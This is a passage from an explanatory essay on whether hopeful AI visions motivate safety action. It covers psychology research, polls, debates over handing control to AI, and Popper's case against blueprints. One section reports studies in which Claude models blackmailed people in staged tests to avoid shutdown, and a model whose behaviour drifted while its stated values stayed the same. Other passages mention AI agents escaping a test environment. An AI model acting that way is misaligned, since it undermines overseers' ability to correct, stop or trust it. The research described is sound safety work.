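The order matters because someone who already has the goal in mind sees the present as something to overcome. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) combined 24 comparisons covering 15,907 participants and found that contrasting plus an if-then plan improved progress towards goals by about 0.34 standard deviations. But in experiments by Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), contrasting increased commitment only among people who thought they could succeed, and reduced it among people who thought they couldn't. Oettingen counts both effects as useful, since people who drop a hopeless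 wish can put their effort into something else.

In experiments by Fernando and colleagues, people who only imagined a utopia became as willing to act as people who also described their own society afterwards. This doesn't quite fit Oettingen and Mayer's findings. Fernando and colleagues suggest that anyone who describes an ideal society compares it with the real one without being asked. The results may instead differ because Fernando and colleagues measured intentions straight away, whereas Oettingen and Mayer measured what people had done two years later. If daydreaming reduces people's effort only once the hard work begins, an immediate questionnaire wouldn't detect the effect.

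Either way, this research is a reason to worry about the many visions that skip the dangerous transition to advanced AI. Their readers imagine the good future but not the obstacles to it, so they do only part of mental contrasting. Adding the obstacles may not be enough, however. *AI 2040* includes many, but it runs in chronological order, with the troubled present first and the good future last. That order failed in Fernando and colleagues' experiment, so some readers might do better to start with the final chapters. *AI 2040* also says that Plan A will probably not happen, which could lead readers to give up.

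The obstacles to a personal goal in Oettingen's exercise are also usually ones a person can do something about, such as a habit or a fear of rejection. A good future with AI faces obstacles that no reader can remove, such as the rivalry between the United States and China. The exercise is therefore more likely to help with a smaller wish, such as passing a particular law, than with a wish for a good future in general.

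### What fear can do

The evidence that fear paralyses people is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles with 27,372 participants. The studies compared people who saw a frightening message, usually about health, with people who saw a milder one or none. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average, slightly less than the effect of utopian writing on willingness to act. The paper found no conditions under which fear backfired.

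Fear worked better when the message also told people what they could do about the danger and that doing it would help. Psychologists call this belief "efficacy" and disagree about how essential it is. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages did some good even without it. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) selected experiments much more strictly in *Threatening Communication* and concluded that a threat changes behaviour only when people feel able to respond. Both results support telling people about a danger and a remedy together.

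An anti-smoking campaign can meet this condition easily, because a smoker can quit. A person who learns that AI might kill everyone can't remove the danger alone, and must believe that many other people will act too. This supports Kendall-Taylor's advice to remind the public that lawmakers can regulate AI. Following that advice doesn't require describing an ideal future, because a frightening message that ended with a bill number and the date of the vote would already give people something to do.

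Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones. Hope may therefore have an advantage in a years-long campaign, although they did not compare hope with fear.

### A mistaken lesson from health campaigns

Some advocates of hopeful AI stories rely on another result from health research, that messages about gains work better than messages about losses. They usually cite a review of 94 studies by Gallagher and Updegraff (2012). A gain-framed message might tell people that wearing sunscreen will keep their skin healthy, and a loss-framed one that going without it will damage their skin. The review found that gain-framed messages were more effective at getting people to take preventive steps such as using sunscreen, exercising or giving up smoking.

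The comparison with AI fails because gain-framed and loss-framed health messages recommend the same action, and differ only in whether they mention the benefit of taking it or the harm of not taking it. An essay about a world without disease and an essay about extinction recommend different actions, if they recommend any. A description of AI curing cancer is a gain-framed message for building AI, not for testing it. A gain-framed message about AI safety could be "if the government tests AI models before release, hospitals can rely on them", and the loss-framed version would be "if the government doesn't test AI models before release, hospitals can't rely on them".

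The effect was also tiny. A correlation of 0.083 is roughly equivalent to 54% of people taking the recommended step instead of 46%. Gallagher and Updegraff found a difference between the two kinds of message only in behaviour, not in the attitudes and intentions that AI campaigners mostly hope to change.

### One danger, four ways to measure success

Climate change is a better comparison, since it also needs collective action against a danger that many people find remote. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-searching task that paid for real trees.

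| Outcome | What raised it most | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel close | 2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Sharing information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Planting trees | Nothing | None |

The gloomy message was by far the best at getting people to share information, but it reduced the number of trees they planted, so whether fear seems to help or harm depends on which behaviour is measured. The letter is the closest exercise to a positive vision, because the writer thinks about someone living in the future and what people are doing now for that person's sake. It raised policy support the most of the 11, but the increase was only 2.6%.

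The result on trees is the most worrying one for anyone who wants to use stories to improve AI safety. None of the 11 exercises could get people to spend a few minutes searching for numbers. An engineer who turns down a job at a company racing to build AI, or a voter who accepts slower growth, gives up much more, and a story is unlikely to get people to do that without some other help.

### Testing messages about AI

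Researchers have begun to test messages about AI itself, but they have mostly compared one warning with another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

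An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a larger trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. Environmental harms ranked first on its index with a score of 100, job losses scored 58, and extinction came last with 14. In the earlier test, job losses had shared the top place. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of the willingness was genuine.

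The essay also argues that campaigners should lead with harms that are specific, local and possible to fight. "Possible to fight" is close to what psychologists mean by efficacy, and people can stop a data centre by turning up at a council meeting. But some of the essay's evidence is weak. It contrasts the roughly 300 people at a London protest about extinction with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania, and signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. It also mentions that three people at the campaign group ControlAI talked to British parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them to back safety measures publicly. A warning that doesn't move the public may still persuade lawmakers, who have the power to respond to it.

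Campaigns may also mobilise people for the wrong thing. A town that blocks a data centre may only move it to another town, and a company that protects children from its chatbot may still race to build superintelligence. Campaigners who care most about extinction would have to connect local complaints to the larger danger. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried a message that does this in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The message that built support for safety rules in all the groups started with jobs, children and privacy, went on to the July escape of OpenAI's agents, and then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure how large this effect would be in the population.

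According to the forum essay, experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

Personal stories may do more than general ones. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future (*The As-If Machine*, 2026). They tested it in two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and one on a cyberattack against satellites (894 participants). In the first, some participants wrote personal stories, such as one about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Others read a story by an expert, or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

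In both experiments, writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Writing the personal story also raised policy support more than reading the expert's did, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, mostly among people who knew little about the subject. So making a danger feel closer doesn't guarantee that people will support a policy to prevent it.

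The science experiment also happened to test a hopeful story. Researchers had designed the expert's story, an inspiring account of a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer, to build support for science. Yet its readers were no more supportive of science funding than people who had written about celebrities or similar topics. Their average support was about 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference too small to mean much. Medical cures are also the most prominent promise in the company visions. This result gives no sign that such promises motivate people, though a single story can't settle the question.

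### Stories that language models read

The newest argument for positive stories concerns their effect on AI models rather than on human readers. *Alignment Pretraining* tested Laine and Hinder's worry about stories of treacherous AI by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

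The researchers used other AI systems to write millions of documents, such as research papers, news reports and film plots, about an AI that has a chance to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. The AI behaves well in some documents and badly in others. Good examples made up about 1% of one model's training text, and bad examples made up about 1% of another's. The researchers then asked the models thousands of questions about similar situations. Each question had one acceptable answer and one misaligned answer, which goes against what the AI's developers and users want.

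A model trained on ordinary text gave the misaligned answer 45% of the time. Adding bad examples to the training text raised this to 51%, while adding good examples cut it to 9%. Removing most writing about AI helped less than adding good examples, reducing the rate to 31%. The good examples also cut misaligned answers from 40% to 6% on questions that none of the documents had covered.

The difference survived the further training that developers normally use to turn a model into a helpful assistant. After identical training of this kind, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model gave misaligned answers 34% of the time and the one that had read good examples 9%. But the model that had read bad examples now gave them 21% of the time, less often than the ordinary one. Models evidently don't just copy the characters they read about, and *Alignment Pretraining*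 suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

The same researchers also tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, but these helped far less than the documents about specific dilemmas. The novels may have contained too much plot and scenery, or the models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about being shut down.

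Results on larger models are mixed. In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, then trained it to reason. The good examples still helped a little on the original multiple-choice questions. In more realistic conversations, a model trained on good examples usually did no better than one trained on bad examples, and on tasks where the model acted by itself there was no clear difference. OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the result might differ in a finished product.

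Anthropic's researchers had more success, including with fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the company's earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged tests to avoid being shut down. A model behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. Partly from this, the researchers concluded that outside familiar situations the model was falling back on what it had read about AI, much of it science fiction. So they trained models on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

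These stories explained the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions, which may be why they worked better than the rewritten novels, though the models were also larger. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. They found that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, but they tested this on models trained on the documents about Claude's principles. They also warn that such training wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its later rewards encouraged cheating.

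Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed that a small amount of contrary training data can undo the effect. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about a fictional trading charter that puts fairness ahead of profit. They then trained it to choose ships, using 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, this fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not find out that its behaviour had changed.

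Baines and colleagues note that leading companies may use better methods than the ones they tested. Still, the same weakness could matter a great deal in a commercial race, because companies train their models on huge numbers of tasks with rewards for success. If a small share of those tasks reward cutting corners, they might outweigh a large collection of good examples.

Even if the effect lasts, it supports a particular kind of writing, which shows an AI making a difficult decision and explains why it chose well. An essay about cured diseases and wealth funds contains almost none of this. Individual writers would also have trouble producing enough. In *Alignment Pretraining*, 1% of the main training text was five billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 novels. AI companies can generate that much themselves, but the models trained with good examples averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general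 tests of ability. A company that feared falling behind its rivals might be unwilling to accept even that drop.

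## Does the public want the futures on offer?

A hopeful vision can motivate only people who want the future it describes. Ruxandra Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports a poll by Blue Rose Research that asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI developers would count as a success. Most respondents didn't want those futures.

| Subject | Answer |
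|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |
| A button that stops AI from advancing | 58% would push it |

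In a random sample of 2,000, chance rarely shifts a result by more than about two percentage points, so it can't explain majorities this large. Wording matters more, as the share against AI running things ranges from 59% to 68% across three differently worded questions. The result about the button may depend even more on what else people could choose. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People with that view who are offered only a stop button must either push it or accept the present speed.

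The respondents were also judging worlds that nobody has lived in. One person may reject a world without work because they picture losing their income, and another because they like their job. The 65% includes both, although a generous dividend might persuade the first and would do little to change the second's mind.

When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, 57% thought AI was advancing too fast. ITIF, a think tank, has accused the firm of partisanship. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismissed an earlier Blue Rose report as Democratic Party messaging because the last slide showed which statements about AI most increased support for Democrats. But other pollsters' results are no more favorable to the industry. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was advancing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull,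 2026). Blue Rose's March survey also had a result that favored AI companies, with 44% of people optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic.

People want some of what the companies promise. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index based on more than 7,300 adults that shows the same split. People expect AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. The company essays are vaguest about work, the subject that worries people most.

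In April, Change Research asked voters what people should do for a living and a sense of purpose if AI keeps taking over work, and nearly 1,000 replied in their own words (*Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, 2026). Most of the answers described people doing different work rather than no longer working. Many named caring for other people or skilled trades, and some questioned whether income should still depend on a job.

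The widest agreement in any of these polls is on a safety measure. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. People evidently didn't need to agree on a good future before supporting a precaution, although supporting it in a poll required no sacrifice.

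On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. These votes are behaviour and can stop a data centre from being built, but they are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Capital B reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. That fits a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year, in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise the cost of electricity (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

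### Hopes and fears in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that, in the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

Pew's survey did not include China, but Ipsos polling published in 2025 by Stanford University's AI Index did. In that polling, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Still, if the gap is anywhere near that large, China's leaders face much less public pressure to slow down than American politicians do.

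Attitudes in Britain look more like those in the United States. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people there were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created.

These surveys mostly cover AI as people know it, so they can't show whether South Koreans or Chinese people would welcome a world without work. In a survey that came closer to that question, with more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, 52% preferred a world that guaranteed everyone a job and 39% preferred one that guaranteed everyone an income. The sample averaged about 17 people per country, too few to compare countries, but the result suggests that a basic income alone wouldn't satisfy many of the people who fear for their jobs.

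In late 2025, Anthropic had an AI system interview some 81,000 Claude users about what they want, and it published the results in 2026. The most common hope, shared by about a fifth, was to do better at work. Others wanted more time, more money or help with running their lives. These users had volunteered, and they were probably more favourable to AI than the public. Even so, they mostly hoped for a better version of the life they had rather than the transformed society in the company essays.

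### The case for handing over control

Much of what Americans reject in the Blue Rose survey is what people in AI call handover, giving AI systems that people judge trustworthy the final say over some or all of society's decisions. *AI 2040* ends with a partial handover. Scott Alexander defended the idea in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*.

Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at their expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think that AI might look after them better than human leaders do. Alexander describes five possible arrangements. The technology analyst Michael Parekh (2026) lists them by name in *AI*, and they include "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo (2026), who quotes Alexander at length in *Handing over humanity*, takes him to favour "God".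 Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, and he suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

The best argument for handing control to AI is that refusing could lead to avoidable deaths. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters compare it with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on driving means accepting deaths that the cars would have prevented. If AI could also prevent wars or epidemics more reliably than any government, insisting on human control might lead to far more deaths.

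The comparison works well for some decisions and badly for others. Researchers can count crashes per million miles, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer is better. Nobody has a similar measure for how much freedom to give up for safety, or how to divide spending between the old and the young. And a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go.

Teslo's objection concerns that choice. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. A defender of handover could answer that an AI which truly served people would let them govern themselves as much as they wanted. But they would then do so only with its permission, and they could not take back control if they had misjudged it.

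Some of the resistance is more about purpose than power. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the blogger Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who had Claude optimise a computer-assisted run through the game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never run the game, but a couple of days of prompting produced a world record. Zhou had the same reaction to this as to Alexander's essay. Nobody was harmed, but people who care about getting good at something may not want a future made up of such victories.

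### Who actually supports it?

After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. This estimate is an impression from conversations, though others have begun to cite it as evidence. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take over from people a "silent consensus". In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from his lecture, he asks how people can keep control of their institutions. Ball says that people in the industry share the belief because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

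In late November, companies quarreled over the subject. Mills reported that many at Anthropic thought humanity should give superintelligent systems some decision-making power, and that rival executives objected. She mentioned an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay about a possible economy in which AI systems decide whom to reward. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei said letting AI finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug, is different from letting it govern. He argued that even if autocracy made decisions faster, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

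Not everyone believes Amodei's denial that he supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that he does from his writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the company ever fully approved the 2023 slide.

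Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that all the companies reject handover without having another plan. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, for instance, hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to monitor and contain untrustworthy AI. For this to work, someone would have to limit how fast AI improves, and by Mowshowitz's account Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. Mowshowitz considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligence.

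### Losing control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might also lose control without deciding to give it up. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, both depend on people less. Companies that rely on AI grow richer and use their money to influence governments. Governments that collect little tax from wages have less reason to listen to wage earners, and machines produce more of the culture. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

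A minister who lets AI draft a budget, check it and answer questions about it still signs the document, but may no longer understand it well enough to refuse. This weakens Amodei's distinction between finishing a task and governing. In *Who Can Say No?*, Martin McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time". McKee says a person has control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and if they have something to lose by failing to. He proposes that companies name a person responsible for every consequential decision, give a supervisor the power to stop the system, and publish how long they take to build AI and how long to check it.

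The best reply to the theory is that people would notice their influence shrinking. AI advisers could warn them, and they still have votes, as the data centre campaigns showed. But noticing may not be enough, because a government that kept slow human officials in charge might fall behind a competitor that didn't, even if the citizens of both would prefer human officials.

The theory also supports one of the better arguments for handover. If competition is going to take control away from people anyway, it may be safer for them to hand it over deliberately, to a system they have tested and on terms they have debated. Critics can accept this reasoning and still say that people should first try to avoid losing control this way.

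### Asking people to design the future

A few projects have asked the public to help design a future, rather than react to somebody else's in a poll. A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, gives them time to question experts and asks them for recommendations. Belgium held one on AI with 60 members in 2024. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and respond to one another's ideas.

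The same nonprofit worked with Anthropic in 2023 on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Roughly half of the public's rules matched Anthropic's own. The participants emphasized objective, balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic had. But nobody asked them whether the company should build superintelligence.

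*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes a workshop that asked about society as a whole, but the organisers invited leaders from universities, companies, government and nonprofits rather than ordinary members of the public. Even this group, which shared much of its picture of a good future, disagreed about concrete steps. Some participants valued openness for its own sake and others as a means to something else. They also differed over whether to open up more AI systems or to make sure that people could really use the open ones, whether openness should be compulsory, and whether it was enough without rules on how people use AI.

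Assemblies could test how firm the Blue Rose answers are. Sixty people who spent several weekends considering a world without work, with figures for the dividend and a say in who paid it, might like that world more or less than the survey respondents did. A government would learn more from either result than from another poll. So far, though, the futures that attract the most money and attention come from companies and AI specialists.

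### Is "humans stay in charge" a shared vision?

The public and the company heads seem to agree that humans should stay in control. In the Blue Rose survey, 68% of people wanted humans to make all major decisions. Altman calls a gradual handover of control to AI a "terrible idea", Alexandr Wang of Meta says society should not accept one, and Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described human control as the company's core belief.

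This vision is thin because it rules out one kind of future but leaves open what people would do with their control. It doesn't specify which people would have control, so it would permit a world where a handful of executives or generals command obedient superintelligence. It also doesn't define a major decision. Amodei told an interviewer in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but many respondents might think humans should keep those decisions.

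A thin agreement could still help rivals coordinate if it specified what each should do. OpenAI's statement partly does this. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't.

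Without those details, a company that plans to race could promise human control as easily as any other. Amodei himself accused unnamed competitors of using such phrases for "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while building much the same products as before. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment. If that is right, the pause is better evidence of its intentions than the statement.

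### Can companies talk the public round?

Some company leaders think the industry has described the future badly. In the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that promised abundance for everyone and called it surprising that so many AI developers talk of doom. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, cites the essay as proof that executives mistake anger about AI's effects for a trust problem that cheerful messages can solve. Wilkins is openly hostile to the companies, but Mills also reports that some leaders worry about presentation, and that some of these are privately frustrated that talk of handover adds to the backlash.

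Better communication could correct misunderstandings, such as the belief, based on an old slide, that Anthropic officially wants an AI god to rule the world. Better communication might also draw attention to medical research, which people already like.

More tactful wording can't do much about the parts of the message that people have understood and disliked. The King's College researchers found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare, and that people "should be angry".

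Companies might do better to change what they offer. Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the former White House economic adviser Bharat Ramamurti concludes from their answers that people want the gains shared broadly and equally. A wealth fund with a published rate would be one way to offer that.

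## Why did Popper warn against blueprints, and do these visions fall under the warning?

Karl Popper argued that even a future most people wanted could turn out badly if a government tried to build it from a fixed design. He developed this argument during the Second World War, while teaching in New Zealand, and called the resulting books his "war effort". He set it out in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, and returned to it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the essay *Utopia and Violence* (1948) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).

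Popper warned against what he called utopian social engineering, in which a government draws up a blueprint of an ideal society and a plan for reaching it. This approach rests on the sensible-sounding argument that people act rationally only if they have an aim, so a government should decide on its ultimate aim before acting. The strong version of the argument for positive visions is similar, because it holds that people must agree on where AI should lead before they can cooperate on safety. But most of its supporters want a vision to inspire people and don't ask a government to enforce it.

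Popper recommended piecemeal social engineering instead. A reformer picks a specific evil, changes one institution to reduce it, watches what happens and corrects any mistakes. Reformers can start at any time, whereas people who insist on settling the ideal first may keep putting off action until conditions are better.

### Popper's case against blueprints

One of Popper's arguments starts from the premise that ultimate aims can't be decided scientifically. Physics can help someone build a plough or an atomic bomb, but it can't determine which they should build. Popper added that an ideal society takes so long to build that its builders must keep the same aim for many years, so anyone who campaigns for a different ideal threatens the whole project. If argument can't settle who is right, he reasoned, the utopian "must win over, or else crush" the competitors.

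Popper also wrote that argument can be extremely helpful in choosing aims, so his conclusion also requires the premise that everyone has to live under a single ideal. People with very different ideas of a good life can share a town peacefully as long as none of them gets to redesign it. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, adds that science can't establish Popper's own aim of reducing suffering any more than it can establish the utopian's aim. But many people can support reducing suffering while keeping their own ideals, which makes it a much safer aim to pursue through government.

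Another argument is that it's hard to learn from many changes made at once. Suppose a government reforms its schools, taxes and police in the same year, and crime falls by 10%. Any of the reforms might be responsible, or two might have helped while the third did harm. With ten reforms, there are 45 pairs that might affect each other. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that larger changes have larger unexpected effects, which force planners to improvise. He called this "unplanned planning". Engineers can design a whole factory at once, but only because they have already learned from mistakes on earlier machines and factories.

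Popper also thought that a grand design needs concentrated power, and that such power makes mistakes hard to detect. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so even a benevolent dictator has to ignore many complaints. Some will be justified, and a dictator who discourages them all can't find out whether the plan is working. If people don't fit the new society, the planners may try to "mould" them until they do.

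The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, gives Soviet examples of how planning can go wrong. Planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make. If the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the directors still had to make the other 200. Planners also judged factories by how much raw material they used, so chandeliers became heavy enough to risk pulling out of the ceiling. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about the chandeliers and proposed putting prices on things, but central planners would set them.

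Ideals may also change before anyone can finish carrying out the design. McKenzie Alexander mentions the Elizabeth Line, a London railway that opened in 2022 and grew out of ideas from 1919. A new society would take longer to build than a railway, and the people who inherited the project might want something else. The steps already taken might then lead away from the new goal, and the sacrifices would have been for nothing. Planners could prevent this only by stopping people from changing their minds, which would take propaganda and censorship.

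Finally, Popper argues that people agree more easily on evils than on ideals. Those who suffer from poverty, war or disease can describe it, and few others would want to change places with them. Nobody has lived in an ideal society, so nobody can report what it is like. Popper therefore expected the fight against particular evils to win broad support and succeed by democratic means.

The argument applies better to some dangers of AI than to others. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI and victims of deepfakes can describe what happened to them, but nobody has lived through a takeover by superintelligent AI. People who doubt that a takeover could happen have only somebody else's description to go on, much like people who doubt a utopia.

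### The ideal a reformer may keep

Readers often miss that Popper allowed reformers to have political ideals, and even blueprints. In the 1940 lecture, he said that a piecemeal politician "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", and may hope that humanity will one day reach perfection. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he wrote that the piecemeal reformer may "cherish some ideals" about society as a whole. He said in *Utopia and Violence* that he had no objection to political ideals as such. Some had come true after people had declared them impossible, including institutions that keep the peace within a country. He thought an international court and police force could work too, and he suggested fighting poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income.

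Popper objected to turning the ideal into the plan of action. Two ministers might both hope for a country where nobody needs a job to live well. One starts a small payment in a single region, checks how it affects health and work, and adjusts the amount. The other abolishes wages throughout the country because the design requires it, and treats every complaint as sabotage. Popper's warning applies only to the second minister, although both have the same vision.

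The size of a reform doesn't determine whether it is utopian either. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper wrote that the piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how large a reform needs to be, whereas the utopian has decided in advance that society needs complete reconstruction. An open mind is harder to observe than a large reform, and Popper found the distinction difficult to apply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, when he wrote his wartime books he still regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. By then, the Soviet Union had forced its peasants onto collective farms, which led to some 10 million deaths. Popper later firmly opposed Soviet communism.

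### Objections to piecemeal reform

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought Popper had misunderstood the source of the danger. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), a review of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Marcuse argued that the basic institutions of modern societies were making them more manipulative and destructive. He thought this was happening even in countries with competing parties and gradual reform, so escaping it might require changing the structure of society. He also did not see how a philosophical idea could explain Stalin's purges.

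McKenzie Alexander agrees with Popper that nobody can plan a whole society, but thinks Popper overlooked an option between planning everything and fixing one thing at a time. Some problems are so connected that a government has to tackle several together. A hiker in fog who only walks uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, which may be much lower than the mountain beyond it. To climb the mountain, the hiker must first go down. Similarly, a government that accepts only immediate improvements may miss a better arrangement that requires temporary losses. McKenzie Alexander's examples of a better approach are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945. Both leaders had a vision of the society they wanted and changed many institutions, but neither tried to plan every detail.

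The assurance game between AI developers has a valley of this kind. When both developers race, they get 4 each, or 8 in total. If only developer A becomes careful, A gets 0 and B gets 7, so the total falls to 7. If both become careful, the total rises to 20. A reformer who changed one developer at a time and reversed any change that made things worse would undo the first change and stop there. Popper could reasonably reply that an agreement covering both developers is a single institution, like the international police force he favoured, but then a piecemeal reform of AI might have to cover several countries from the start.

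Another objection is that reform without a direction favours whoever already has power. Popper acknowledged that critics see cautious politicians as opportunists who are "pushed along instead of driving ahead", and he did not fully defend such politicians. If reformers always tackle the most urgent evil, someone still has to decide which evil that is. A legislature could pass a good law on deepfakes one year and a good law on children's chatbots the next without ever voting on whether companies should build superintelligence, which would leave the most important decision to the companies.

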